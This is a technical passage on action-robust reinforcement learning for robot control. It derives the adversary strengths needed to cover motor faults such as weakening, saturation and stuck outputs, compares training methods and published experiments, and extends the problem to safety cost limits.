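The conditions below do not come from a published source. They follow from the definition of the NR-MDP, in which the joint executes (1 − α)a + αā. They assume that actions are torques between −1 and 1 and that the policy is deterministic, so the adversary can work out the command from the state. To reproduce a fault, the adversary must find a permitted ā that makes the blended action equal to e. Such an ā exists if

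|e − (1 − α)a| ≤ α

and the adversary covers the fault fully if this holds for every command a.

For weakening, e = ka. The left side is then largest at a full command, a = 1, where the condition becomes |k − 1 + α| ≤ α. This holds when

α ≥ (1 − k)/2

At the smallest such α, the adversary plays the opposite of the command, ā = −a, and the blended action is (1 − 2α)a = ka.

For saturation at a fraction u, commands within the cap pass unchanged, and the adversary can achieve this by agreeing with them. The hardest command to reproduce is again a = 1. The joint should execute u, and the least that blending can produce is (1 − α) − α. The condition is therefore

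α ≥ (1 − u)/2

For example, a cap at 0.6 requires α = 0.2, because a full command opposed by ā = −1 then gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

A stuck output is harder to cover, because the motor may push the wrong way. If it is stuck at c, the worst command is a full one in the opposite direction, and the adversary has to overcome it and still supply c. This requires

α ≥ (1 + |c|)/2

With c = 0.5, for instance, α must be at least 0.75. When the controller commands −1, the adversary plays 1 and the joint executes −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. Representing a motor stuck at full torque requires α = 1, which leaves the controller with no influence.

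The table applies the weakening formula to three levels of damage. The additive adversary from the previous section needs an ε of at least 1 − k, because it must remove that share of a full command by itself.

| Effectiveness k | Smallest blending weight α | Check at full command, with ā = −1 | Smallest additive bound ε | Largest torque of the faulty joint (newton-metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
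| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The adversary strengths used in published experiments cover only mild faults. Tessler and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, the largest of which covers weakening only down to k = 0.6. Nie and colleagues used ε up to 0.3, which reaches k = 0.7. Zhang and colleagues test joints at k = 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which would require α to be 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. A policy may still tolerate a fault outside the set, but its worst-case return no longer measures how well it does so.

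Within the set, the guarantee also holds for faults that begin partway through a run or get gradually worse. Once the controller's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so an adversary that changes its behaviour over time can do no more harm than the best one without memory. The guarantee assumes that the reward depends on the executed action and that the engineer knows the true worst case, which a trained adversary may fail to find.

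The blending adversary can reproduce a bias only for some commands. Suppose the motor adds 0.05 to every command, which is 0.6 newton-metres. With α = 0.1, the adversary can reproduce this for commands up to 0.5, where its maximum output is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. At a command of 0.6, the faulty motor delivers 0.65, but the adversary can produce at most 0.64. In general, it can reproduce a positive bias b only for commands up to 1 − b/α, so no α below 1 works for all commands. The additive adversary can reproduce the same bias with ε = 0.05.

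To reproduce a delay, the adversary would need to know an earlier command, which the state doesn't normally contain. Even if the engineer adds that command to the state, a command can change from 1 to −1 in a single step, so full coverage again needs α = 1. It makes more sense to put a known delay directly into the simulator and include recent commands in the state.

The same applies to a torque cap that falls with speed. An NR-MDP could cover it if α varied with the state as α(s) = (1 − u(ω))/2, but the adversary could then cause many disturbances that never occur in the motor. Since the physics of the cap is known, the engineer can simulate it directly and use the adversary for what remains uncertain.

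One such uncertainty is magnetic saturation, which reduces torque by a larger proportion at large commands than at small ones. Tao and colleagues model it as e = a(1 − β|a|) and fit β to measurements. The shortfall at full command is β, so α must be at least β/2. Blending suits this fault because it also disturbs large commands more than small ones.

These results change if the policy's actions are target angles. Ignoring damping, a motor weakened to k behaves as though the target had moved from q* to q + k(q* − q), where q is the joint's current angle. If both angles can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the adversary needs α of at least 1 − k to reproduce this, twice as much as before. For example, if the motor is dead and the joint is at q = −1 with a target of 1, the adversary has to move the target to −1, which requires α = 1.

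The conditions for matching a fault also change if the policy randomizes its torques, because the adversary cannot see which torque the policy has drawn. It can scale every possible draw by k only if it adds no torque (ā = 0) and α = 1 − k.

### Why overrides do not represent a lasting fault

In a PR-MDP, each command takes effect unchanged with probability 1 − ρ, regardless of the adversary's policy, but a weakened motor alters every nonzero command. A PR-MDP with ρ below 1 therefore cannot model a lasting weakening, power loss or stuck output, however harmful each override is.

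Long runs of overrides are also rare, as the previous section showed. With ρ = 0.1, the chance that the next ten steps are all overrides is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

At 100 steps per second, ten steps last a tenth of a second. A simulation would run for about three and a half years, on average, before ten overrides occurred in a row.

Overrides can still produce the same average torque as a faulty motor. If every override reverses a constant command a, the average executed action is (1 − 2ρ)a. With ρ = 0.1 this is 0.8a, the same as for a motor weakened to k = 0.8. Over one second of full commands, the average usually falls between about 0.68 and 0.92. A joint with enough inertia to smooth out single steps would respond similarly to overrides and weakening, so training against overrides could protect somewhat against mild weakening.

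Override stops resembling a weakened motor when the task needs a burst of full torque. Under override with ρ = 0.1, the controller typically gets several uninterrupted steps to catch the link after it slips, whereas a weakened motor is weak at every step. The policy might learn a recovery movement that works against every override in training but that the faulty motor is never strong enough to complete.

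Making ρ depend on the state can create a lasting override, as with the push counter in the previous section. The engineer would add a fault flag that never resets and set ρ to 1 once the flag is on. The adversary would then control every motor for the rest of the run, which is far worse than a fault in one motor. To model a single-motor fault, the engineer must also restrict the adversary's actions, for example by letting it send only zero torque to that motor.

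### One dead motor or every motor at once

On a robot with many motors, the same α normally applies to all of them, and the adversary can attack them all at once. Suppose two motors, each with a maximum torque of 12 newton-metres, drive the example joint. If one fails, the other can still hold the link horizontal, which takes only 9.8 newton-metres. The engineer wants a policy that still works after the loss of either motor.

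Covering one dead motor requires α = 0.5. But an adversary with α = 0.5 can cancel the full command to both motors, so no policy can hold the link in the worst case. Training therefore provides little guidance on how to survive the single-motor fault the engineer cares about.

Lowering α makes the task possible again. When both motors receive full commands, the joint is guaranteed 24(1 − 2α) newton-metres, which exceeds 9.8 as long as α is below about 0.30. But at that strength the adversary covers weakening of both motors only down to about k = 0.41. It can never switch one off, so a policy trained against it may be unable to manage with a single motor.

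No single value of α works, because the adversary is too strong for the task above 0.30 but does not cover the fault below 0.5. The same conflict arises on a four-legged robot with twelve leg motors, where α = 0.5 would let the adversary make all four legs limp at once.

The conflict is worth resolving when other parts of the machine have spare strength. Stolte's survey concerns vehicles whose remaining brakes, motors and steering can compensate for a faulty actuator. If a joint has only one motor, control can't compensate for a complete loss of power. *Exponential Auto-Tuning Fault-Tolerant Control of N Degrees-of-Freedom Manipulators Subject to Torque Constraints* excludes such a loss from its method and suggests repair, replacement or an additional actuator.

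### Restricting which joints fail and for how long

The simplest fix is to give each motor its own blending weight, α_i. If maintenance records show that knee motors can weaken to k = 0.6 and hip motors only to 0.9, the weights are 0.2 for the knees and 0.05 for the hips. Uneven loads may justify different weights. Zhong and colleagues point out that holding a tilted posture to extend an arm's reach can concentrate load on particular leg joints and increase the risk of overheating. But if any motor might fail completely, every α_i has to be 0.5, and the adversary can again disable the whole robot.

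Limiting the number of faulty motors addresses this. The adversary picks at most m motors and leaves the rest healthy. In the two-motor example with m = 1 and α = 0.5, full commands to both motors produce at least 12 newton-metres of torque, so the policy can hold the link.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to teams of cooperating agents in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. They let one agent per run act as an adversary, and argue that preparing for every agent to turn hostile makes a policy too cautious. The agents can be the joints of a robot. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test environments, includes tasks that divide a simulated robot among several agents, and gives a malfunctioning leg as an example of a disturbance in these tasks.

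The limit m needs to reflect how faults occur. A robot with twelve motors has 12 possible single faults, 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Zhong and colleagues cite the number of combinations as a reason for focusing on single faults, although in training they impair all three joints of one leg together. Some causes affect every motor, such as a falling battery voltage, which lowers V in the equation for the torque cap and which a set with m = 1 would not cover. The engineer can combine several sets to cover, for example, either one dead motor or a 10 percent weakening of all twelve.

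A limit on the number of faults is still too loose if the adversary can choose a different motor at each step. It could disable the front left knee at one moment and the rear right hip at the next, so the robot could never shift its weight onto legs that stay healthy. The fault has to persist. One way to ensure this is to make it a hidden part of the state, f, which records the faulty motor and how badly it is damaged. If nature or the adversary chooses f before the run and it then stays fixed, the objective is

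max over π of ( min over f in F of J_r(π, f) )

where F is the list of possible faults. As with the motor that may be wired backwards, the policy needs memory to learn f from how the robot responds. On the single-motor joint, a motor weakened to k = 0.5 delivers 5 newton-metres less than a command of 10, which changes the joint's velocity by 0.1 radians per second within one step.

Li and colleagues hold the hidden fault fixed in this way and have each agent update its belief about the fault by Bayes' rule. They prove that if there are finitely many fault types, each with nonzero prior probability, a policy based on the updated belief eventually does at least as well as one based only on the prior. This guarantee may come too late for a robot, which may fall within a second of the fault.

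When the list of faults is short, an assessor can also test all of them instead of relying on a trained adversary. Zhang and colleagues do this for single-joint faults on a four-legged robot, where twelve joints and four levels of damage give 48 faults. For each number of faulty joints from two to eight, they test a sample of 256 conditions.

Fixing the fault for the whole run leaves out those that develop or begin during it. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the adversary change a physical parameter during the run, but by no more than L per step. Applied to a motor's effectiveness, the rule is

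|k at step t + 1 − k at step t| ≤ L

A motor that loses half its torque over ten seconds, at a hundred steps a second, needs L = 0.0005. Zouitine and colleagues prove that a Bellman equation still works if the controller can observe the parameter. If the parameter is hidden, they cannot guarantee that the equation converges or that a policy based only on the current state is optimal. They therefore also test a version in which the policy receives the previous state and action, from which it can partly infer the parameter.

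A small L excludes sudden failures. Setting L = 1 would allow them, but the motor could then fail and recover from one step to the next. For permanent damage, an engineer could instead require that k never increases. Torque could then disappear in a single step but not return, so the adversary would have to choose when to make its one irreversible move. With a loose connector, torque does return, so the engineer could instead set a minimum duration for each interruption.

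## Training a policy against the adversary

Once the engineer has chosen the kind of adversary and its strength, the goal of training is to find the policy with the best worst-case return. The worst case depends on the policy, so the most harmful adversary may change each time the policy improves. Training methods usually alternate between updating the policy and updating the adversary, and differ mainly in how much they update one before switching to the other.

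### Policy iteration with an adversary

Tessler and colleagues begin with problems small enough to solve exactly. Their probabilistic robust policy iteration (PR-PI) solves a PR-MDP by starting from any adversary and repeating two stages:

1. Keep the adversary ν fixed and find the controller's best policy π against it. A fixed adversary is just part of the environment, so any method for ordinary MDPs can do this.
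2. Compute Q(s, b), the return from executing action b in state s if π and ν stay as they are from the next step on. In each state, the new adversary takes the action b with the smallest Q(s, b). This is its greedy response.

In the earlier walking robot example with ρ = 0.1, the ledge is worth 10 if the robot doesn't fall, and the safe route is worth 9. If the first adversary is harmless, the controller chooses the ledge for an expected value of 10. The adversary's greedy response is to step off the ledge whenever it gets the chance, which lowers the ledge's value to 8.1. The controller then switches to the safe route. Another round changes nothing, so the method stops.

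Soft PR-PI moves the adversary only part of the way. If ν′ is the greedy response, the update is

new ν = (1 − η)ν + ην′

where the step size η is above 0 and at most 1. Setting η = 1 gives PR-PI again. This is a Frank-Wolfe step, a form of gradient descent that always produces a valid policy, whereas an ordinary gradient step could make some probabilities negative. Tessler and colleagues prove that the greedy response is also the policy that points most strongly downhill along the gradient of the return. An algorithm that knows only the gradient can therefore find it.

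Let V_k be the controller's best return against the adversary of round k, and V* the value that both players reach in equilibrium. The error shrinks in every round:

largest |V_k − V*| ≤ (1 − η + γη) × largest |V_{k−1} − V*|

In each round, the share 1 − η of the adversary that stays the same leaves the error unchanged, while the share η that responds greedily multiplies it by γ, like one pass of the Bellman equation. Together they multiply the error by 1 − η + ηγ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for η = 1 and 0.999 for η = 0.1, so under the bound, halving the error takes about 69 rounds in the first case and about 690 in the second. Each round includes solving a whole MDP. The robot needed far fewer rounds because the bound is for the worst-case problem.

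The proof also shows that V_k approaches V* from above, so before convergence, the return against the current adversary is higher than the return the policy can guarantee.

Small steps slow convergence but may be less sensitive to errors in the estimated values. Tessler and colleagues expect this because it holds for a similar method without an adversary, but they do not analyze it. They warn that a small change in the adversary can still change the controller's policy completely. With η = 0.1, the robot's adversary causes a fall on 4.7 percent of ledge steps after six updates, and the ledge is worth 9.08. After the seventh update, the fall rate is 5.2 percent, the ledge is worth 8.98, and the robot takes the other route. A learning algorithm would then stop collecting data on the ledge, even though it needs the values there to determine whether the switch was right.

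### Why the method is only a heuristic for blending

In an NR-MDP, unlike in a PR-MDP, the adversary's best action depends on the controller's action at the same step, so the greedy response to the old controller may be useless against the new one.

In the earlier game, where the reward is the size of the executed action and α = 0.1, the controller and adversary can cycle forever if each keeps responding greedily to the other. If the adversary plays −1, the controller's best reply is also −1, which earns 1. The adversary then switches to 1, which lowers the reward to 0.8. The controller follows by switching to 1, which raises the reward back to 1, and the adversary returns to −1.

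With soft updates at η = 0.1, the adversary settles close to an even mixture of −1 and 1, and the controller's best return against it stays between 0.9 and 0.91. But the controller still plays a single action, which keeps switching between 1 and −1, and either action guarantees only 0.8. The training return therefore overstates what the policy guarantees by about 0.1.

In a correct second stage, the adversary would minimize the value of the controller's best reply, which requires solving a small game over random actions in every state. Tessler and colleagues note that a method with this stage would reduce the error by a factor of γ per round. But neither a single minimization nor a single gradient step solves the game in general. Tessler and colleagues still use the soft method for NR-MDPs and describe it as a heuristic.

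### The version with neural networks

A robot's joint angles and velocities are continuous, so a table of values is impractical. Tessler and colleagues therefore adapt deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two neural networks. The actor outputs an action for each state, and the critic estimates Q. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. Action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG) adds a third network, the adversary, and adjusts its weights to lower the same estimate.

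Training for the PR-MDP repeats these steps:

1. Execute the actor's action π(s) with probability 1 − ρ and the adversary's action ν(s) otherwise, with some exploration noise. Store the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state.
2. Draw a random batch of stored steps and move the critic's estimate for each executed action toward r + γ[(1 − ρ) Q(s′, π(s′)) + ρ Q(s′, ν(s′))].
3. Update the actor on the same batch.
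4. After ten updates of the actor and critic, update the adversary once.

If θ stands for the actor's weights and φ for the adversary's, the two gradients are

actor: (1 − ρ) E[ ∇_θ π(s) ∇_a Q(s, a) ] at a = π(s)

adversary: ρ E[ ∇_φ ν(s) ∇_a Q(s, a) ] at a = ν(s)

Training updates the actor by gradient ascent and the adversary by gradient descent. The factors 1 − ρ and ρ only change the size of the steps.

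For the NR-MDP, α replaces ρ in the gradients, and the machine executes the blended action. The critic's target becomes r + γ Q(s′, (1 − α)π(s′) + αν(s′)), and both players' updates use the slope of Q at the blended action.

A single critic is enough because it learns the value of an executed action, whether the actor or the adversary chose it. The software must therefore store the executed action. If it stored the actor's command on a step that the adversary overrode, the critic would learn the command's value from the result of the adversary's action.

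The ten actor updates replace the first stage of the exact method, which trains the controller until it can no longer improve. The convergence proof does not apply to neural networks, even for the PR-MDP.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tuned AR-DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tried adversary strengths of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and gave the actor 2, 5, 10 or 20 updates for each update of the adversary. They trained each configuration with five random seeds. They then scored the final policies over 100 runs without an adversary, on robots whose mass differed from training, so the best settings are those that helped most with changed mass.

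For the PR-MDP, the best adversary strength was between 0.1 and 0.15, and performance fell above and below that range. The chosen settings were ρ = 0.1 and ten actor updates per adversary update. The NR-MDP often did well too, but small changes in its settings could change the results radically, and no clear pattern emerged. Its chosen settings were α = 0.1 and one actor update per adversary update.

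They then used these settings on other simulated robots and replaced the policy's action with a random one at varying rates. On most tasks, both versions beat ordinary DDPG, even without disturbance. The PR-MDP version did poorly at balancing a pole (the InvertedPendulum task). They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong, or that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum. Liu and colleagues later trained a different algorithm on the pendulum at ρ = 0.2 and found that it held up better than a non-robust one. This is some evidence against the first explanation, although their runs lasted only 100 steps.

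Two further experiments tested where the gains came from. In the first, the actor collected all the data without interference, and the adversary appeared only in the updates. The NR-MDP version kept most of its advantage, but the PR-MDP version also needed the adversary's actions in the data. A likely reason is that an override can be far from any action the actor takes, so the critic has to extrapolate its value if the data contain no overrides. A blended action with α = 0.1, by contrast, stays close to the actor's own.

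The second experiment reversed the schedule and gave the adversary more updates than the actor. Performance got worse, although in theory this change shouldn't matter in a PR-MDP, where the order of moves makes no difference. Since the total number of steps was the same, the actor also received fewer updates, and Tessler and colleagues could not separate the effect of this from the effect of a stronger adversary.

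None of these tests used an adversary trained against the finished policy. They show that AR-DDPG tolerated random actions and some changes in mass, but they don't measure the worst-case return that the method is meant to maximize.

### Certificates for small problems

In problems with finitely many states and actions, an algorithm can learn a robust policy from experience and also bound how good it is. Liu and colleagues' Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC) does this for the PR-MDP. It keeps an optimistic (deliberately too high) and a pessimistic (deliberately too low) estimate of every Q value, and the gap between them narrows as it collects data. The controller explores promising actions by taking the one with the highest optimistic estimate, while the adversary explores harmful actions by taking the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate.

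The two estimates at the starting state form a certificate. With high probability, the policy's true worst-case return and the best achievable worst-case return both lie between them. If the estimates are 7.5 and 8.1, the policy's worst-case return is at least 7.5 and at most 0.6 below the best achievable. The algorithm outputs the policy with the narrowest certificate.

The theory measures the cost of learning by regret, the total shortfall in worst-case return over all training episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability

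regret ≤ O( √(S A H³ K) ι + S² A H³ ι² )

where ι is a logarithmic factor. The first term dominates after many episodes. It grows with the square root of K, so the average shortfall per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. No algorithm can improve on this growth by more than logarithmic factors, even in an ordinary MDP. By this measure, learning to withstand overrides is about as hard as learning without them.

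Liu and colleagues also give a version that doesn't learn a model of the transitions. It needs less computation per step, but its bound on the number of episodes has H⁵ in place of H³.

The bounds are still far too large for planning a robot's training. Suppose the engineer divides the example joint's motion into 50 angles and 50 velocities, allows 11 torques, and runs episodes of 100 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. The bound for learning a policy within 1 point of the best return is then more than 10¹³ episodes, even without its constants and logarithms.

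In tests, ARRLC trained with ρ = 0.2 on the pendulum and on a small grid with a cliff. It collected much more reward than a non-robust algorithm when random actions or a fixed harmful action replaced some of the chosen actions. It also learned faster than an earlier robust method. The harmful action was a step down in the grid and a push of 0.5 newtons to the left on the pendulum. An adaptive adversary might have done more damage than these fixed actions.

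### Newer methods for continuous control

AR-DDPG leaves the engineer to choose the strength and to train the adversary well. Later methods try to remove one burden or the other.

*Adaptive strength.* *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* first shows why a fixed strength is awkward. With blending, α = 0.2 clearly reduced the undisturbed return on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, while α = 0.01 preserved it but usually added less robustness. The method, called A2P, starts at α = 0.1 and adjusts α during training. If d is the current distance between the two players' actions and D is its moving average, the updates are

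new D = βD + (1 − β)d

new α = α + c × sign(D − d) × σ(|D − d|)

where c is a learning rate, σ sets the size of the change and β controls how slowly the average moves. The paper's text describes weakening the attack when the actions are close, but this formula strengthens it when d falls below its average. Anyone reusing the method should check the sign in the code.

In runs of a million training steps on four simulated robots, with five seeds, A2P's training curves stayed close to the ordinary algorithm's on most tasks, while a fixed α lowered them. The evidence that adaptation itself helps is weaker. With β = 1, the average D never leaves its starting value of 0, so α can only move in one direction. Yet at that setting the Hopper policy's return under an attack on its observations was 2,566, compared with 2,621 at the best setting, with standard deviations of about 800. The paper also tests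 changed mass and friction but reports no test against an adversary that disturbs the trained policy's actions.

*A critic that assumes the worst.* Nie and colleagues do without an adversary network. They train a second critic, Q_adv, with the target

r + γ × min over δ of Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ), with every component of δ between −ε and ε

A short gradient search finds the δ that lowers Q_adv most. Because the same minimum appears in the target at every step, Q_adv accounts for an adversary that plans ahead. The policy then maximizes a weighted sum of the ordinary critic and Q_adv, with a weight ω of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary critic. This keeps the normal return high, but the policy no longer solves the pure max-min problem.

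The policy gradients from the two critics sometimes conflict. When they do, the method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other. Without this step, the return on Hopper under one of the stronger attacks was 1,025 instead of 2,554.

Nie and colleagues test against random disturbances and against attacks that use a critic trained for the specific policy. The table gives average returns for TD3 (an improved form of DDPG), for the better of the two 2019 models, and for their method, OA-TD3. In each cell, the first number is the return without a disturbance and the second is the return under the strongest attack.

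| Task | TD3 | NR-MDP or PR-MDP | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest returns on all four tasks, with and without the attack, but on three of them the attack still reduces its return by about three quarters. The comparison with the 2019 models is less informative because their returns on Ant and HalfCheetah are very low even without a disturbance. Those policies had barely learned the tasks, which may be due to the settings as much as the method.

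The results also show that testing with random disturbances reveals little about how vulnerable a policy is to attack. On Ant, random disturbances reduced the TD3 policy's return by 2 percent, while the strongest attack reduced it by 87 percent.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) estimates worst-case returns without an adversary or a second critic. It reweights the policy's existing runs, giving more weight to actions that a harmful disturbance would make more likely. The disturbance is applied to the policy's observations rather than its actions, so the results are not evidence of action robustness. The method would be hard to transfer to overrides, because an override can use actions that the policy almost never takes, and the policy's runs contain little information about them.

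### Diagnosing a training run

An engineer can detect most failures by regularly recording the policy's return under three conditions: without an adversary, against the current adversary, and against a new adversary trained from scratch while the policy is frozen. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the new adversary with the reward's sign reversed.

| Problem | What the curves show |
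|---|---|
| Weak adversary | The current adversary barely lowers the return, but a fresh one lowers it sharply |
| Cycling | The return against the current adversary keeps rising and falling, and saved earlier adversaries do more harm than the current one |
| Unsolvable task | The return against the adversary drops to that of an untrained policy and stays there, often along with the return without an adversary |
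| Gains from exploration only | The return without an adversary beats that of ordinary training, but a fresh adversary does as much damage as before |

The trained adversary may be too weak, since it follows only the local slope of the critic and can get stuck. The engineer can give it more updates or restart it from several random initial networks. The actor should still keep its full number of updates, given the 2019 result with the reversed schedule. The engineer can also compare the adversary with a simple rule. On the example joint, an adversary trained to make the link drop should do at least as much harm as one that always pushes the link down with full torque.

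Testing a policy against one fresh adversary may not be enough. Andam and colleagues tested each of their policies against 2,328 trained attackers and found that the attacker settings that worked best against one policy often failed against another. In one comparison, the policy with the best mean return still failed catastrophically against some attackers, so an assessor should ask for the lowest return and the number of attackers tested. The tests should also include stronger attacks than those used in training, as in *Taming the Adversary* (2026), where policies trained with forces of up to 2.5 also face forces of 4 and 6.

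The return normally drops after each adversary update and recovers as the actor adapts. In the exact method, though, the return at the end of each round never rises from one round to the next. Repeated rises in this end-of-round return suggest cycling, in which the actor relearns old responses while the adversary forgets old attacks.

Soft PR-PI avoids such forgetting by averaging the adversary's responses. The adversary still plays its response from j rounds ago with probability η(1 − η)^j, so with η = 0.1 it plays the last seven responses only about half the time. A neural network trained by gradient descent does not store its earlier responses, but the engineer can save copies of the adversary and draw one at random, with these probabilities, at each override. With blending, the controller may also need a randomized policy, since averaging the adversary did not stop the controller from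 flipping in the example above.

An adversary can be strong enough to make the task unsolvable. A force calculation before training can rule out some strengths, like the one that gave a limit of about 0.09 for holding the link horizontal. If the calculation is inconclusive, the engineer can start from a policy trained without an adversary and raise the strength slowly. If the return collapses at about the same strength for every seed, even with longer training, the task is probably unsolvable beyond that strength. If it collapses only when training begins at full strength, the actor never got enough reward to learn from, and raising the strength gradually fixes this.

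Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attack that is harmless in open space can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross. They limit the attack in each state so that a chosen fraction of the gap between the normal and the worst-case return remains achievable. If the normal return is 10, the worst-case return is 0 and the fraction is 0.3, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 3. They report that training this way gives better robustness across a wide range of attack strengths than training at one fixed strength.

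A drawback of the method is that it doesn't change the ranking of actions when the strongest attack would destroy all reward everywhere, because every action then keeps the same fraction of its normal value. The walking robot would stay on the ledge, because 30 percent of 10 is still more than 30 percent of 9.

Training against an adversary can improve a policy solely by increasing exploration. In the 2019 experiments, the PR-MDP version beat DDPG even without added exploration noise, because the adversary's actions made the robot explore. This exploration is useful but doesn't require an adversary. To separate its effect from that of adversarial training, the engineer can train a comparison policy with random overrides at the same ρ and test both policies against new adversaries.

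Nie and colleagues include a control of this kind in their experiments with PPO, another standard algorithm. On Hopper, training with random noise raised the return under the strongest attack from 1,473 to 1,773, while their full method reached 2,575. Random noise accounts for at most about a quarter of the improvement. On Walker2d, random noise lowered the return from 1,319 to 899. If the control does as well as the policy trained against the adversary, the adversary adds nothing, and the engineer should either strengthen it or keep the random overrides, which require less computation.

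## Adding cost limits to the adversarial problem

An adversary that learns to lower the reward may overlook the disturbance that makes a machine unsafe. For instance, it may learn to keep a robot away from its goal but never to steer it into a person. A safety limit therefore needs its own worst case. Adding one to the action-robust problem gives an action-robust CMDP:

max over π of ( min over ν of J_r(π, ν) ) subject to ( max over ν of J_c(π, ν) ) ≤ B

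Here J_r(π, ν) and J_c(π, ν) are the expected discounted reward and cost when the controller follows π and the adversary follows ν. Against every adversary, a feasible policy's cost is at most B and its reward is at least its worst-case value. The adversary that minimizes reward may not be the one that maximizes cost, so the policy will often do better than one of these guarantees.

For a fixed policy, each adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses this fact to prove that an adversary that disturbs observations has a deterministic best strategy, whether it maximizes cost or reward. The same argument works for overrides and blending. An adversary that maximizes reward can push a policy into fast, unsafe behaviour that an assessor who watches only the return would miss.

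### The cost equation

For a fixed policy π, let Q_c(s, a) be the worst-case expected cost of executing action a in state s and following π afterwards:

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ V_c(s′) ]

In a PR-MDP, the adversary uses each override to execute the action with the highest expected cost:

V_c(s) = (1 − ρ) Q_c(s, π(s)) + ρ max over a of Q_c(s, a)

If π is random, the first term becomes the average of Q_c over the actions that π might draw. In an NR-MDP, the equation is

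V_c(s) = max over ā of E[ Q_c(s, (1 − α)a + αā) ], with a drawn from π

The average is inside the maximum because the adversary does not see the draw.

As with rewards, each pass through either equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so an engineer can solve a small problem exactly or train a neural network with the right-hand side as its target. *TCRL* (2026) trains such a worst-case cost network for disturbed observations and applies the limit to the network's output instead of the ordinary expected cost.

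These equations only evaluate a given policy, unlike the Bellman equation for worst-case reward, which includes a choice of controller action. The budget covers the total cost from the start of the run, so the acceptable risk in one state depends on the risk taken in others.

The ledge from the two-route example shows how differently cost behaves under the two models. Suppose a fall costs 1 and there is no discounting. At ρ = 0.04, the worst-case cost is 0.04 on the last step along the ledge. One step earlier it is

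0.96 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.078

Under override, the cost thus builds up gradually with the number of steps, but under blending a small change in a policy's output can make it jump enough to use up the whole budget. With α = 0.2 and the earlier margin of 0.25 for the executed action, the robot is safe if it commands 0. But a command of 0.1 lets the adversary produce 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28, so the worst-case cost is 1. The largest safe command is (0.25 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.06.

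### When the limit makes randomizing worthwhile

At ρ = 0.04, the short route is worth 10 × 0.96² = 9.22 and the safe route is worth 9, so without a cost limit the robot takes the ledge. Now suppose the probability of a fall must be at most 0.05. The ledge alone exceeds this limit, while the safe route uses none of it. If the robot takes the ledge with probability q, its worst-case cost is 0.078q. The largest permitted q is about 0.64, which guarantees a reward of

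9 + 0.64 × 0.216 = 9.14

The best deterministic policy within the limit is the safe route, with a reward of 9. Tessler and colleagues proved that a PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but this example shows that the result no longer holds once a cost limit is added.

Randomizing between routes meets the limit only on average, as in an ordinary CMDP. On runs that take the ledge, the risk of a fall is still 7.8 percent. If the limit is meant to protect whoever is nearby on a given run, the engineer should apply it to each route separately, which leaves only the safe route.

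A Lagrange multiplier finds the right mixture here. With a penalty of λ = 2.76 for a fall, the ledge has a value of 9.22 − 2.76 × 0.078 ≈ 9, the same as the safe route. This works because the override that loses the most reward is also the one that causes the fall.

### Why one adversary is not enough

In other tasks, the adversary must choose between lowering the reward and raising the cost. Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse by a busy aisle or a quiet one. The busy aisle gives a reward of 10, but at one step an override can either stall the robot, which lowers the reward by 2, or steer it into a shelf, which raises the cost by 1. The quiet aisle gives a reward of 9.7, and overrides there are harmless. Let ρ be 0.1 and the cost budget be 0.05.

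In the busy aisle, the worst-case reward is 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 9.8 and the worst-case cost is 0.1. The best policy takes each aisle half the time, which guarantees a reward of 9.75 and uses the entire budget.

Suppose the engineer trains with the Lagrangian. If separate adversaries attack reward and cost, the overrides reduce the busy aisle's value by

2ρ + λρ = (2 + λ)ρ

A single adversary that attacks the combined quantity r − λc has to use each override for one purpose or the other. It reduces the value by only

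max(2, λ)ρ

With separate adversaries, the two aisles score equally at λ = 1. When λ is below 1, the robot takes the busy aisle and exceeds the budget, so λ rises. When λ is above 1, the robot takes the quiet aisle and λ falls. Training therefore settles at λ = 1, which is the correct value.

With a single adversary, the outcome depends on where λ starts. If λ starts below 2, the adversary always stalls the robot and never causes a collision. The measured cost is then zero, so λ falls to 0 and the robot takes the busy aisle every time, even though a different adversary could cause collisions in 10 percent of runs, twice the budget. If λ starts above 2, the adversary causes collisions instead, and λ settles near 3. The average cost is then correct, but training assigns the busy aisle a reward of 10, when the guaranteed reward is only 9.8.

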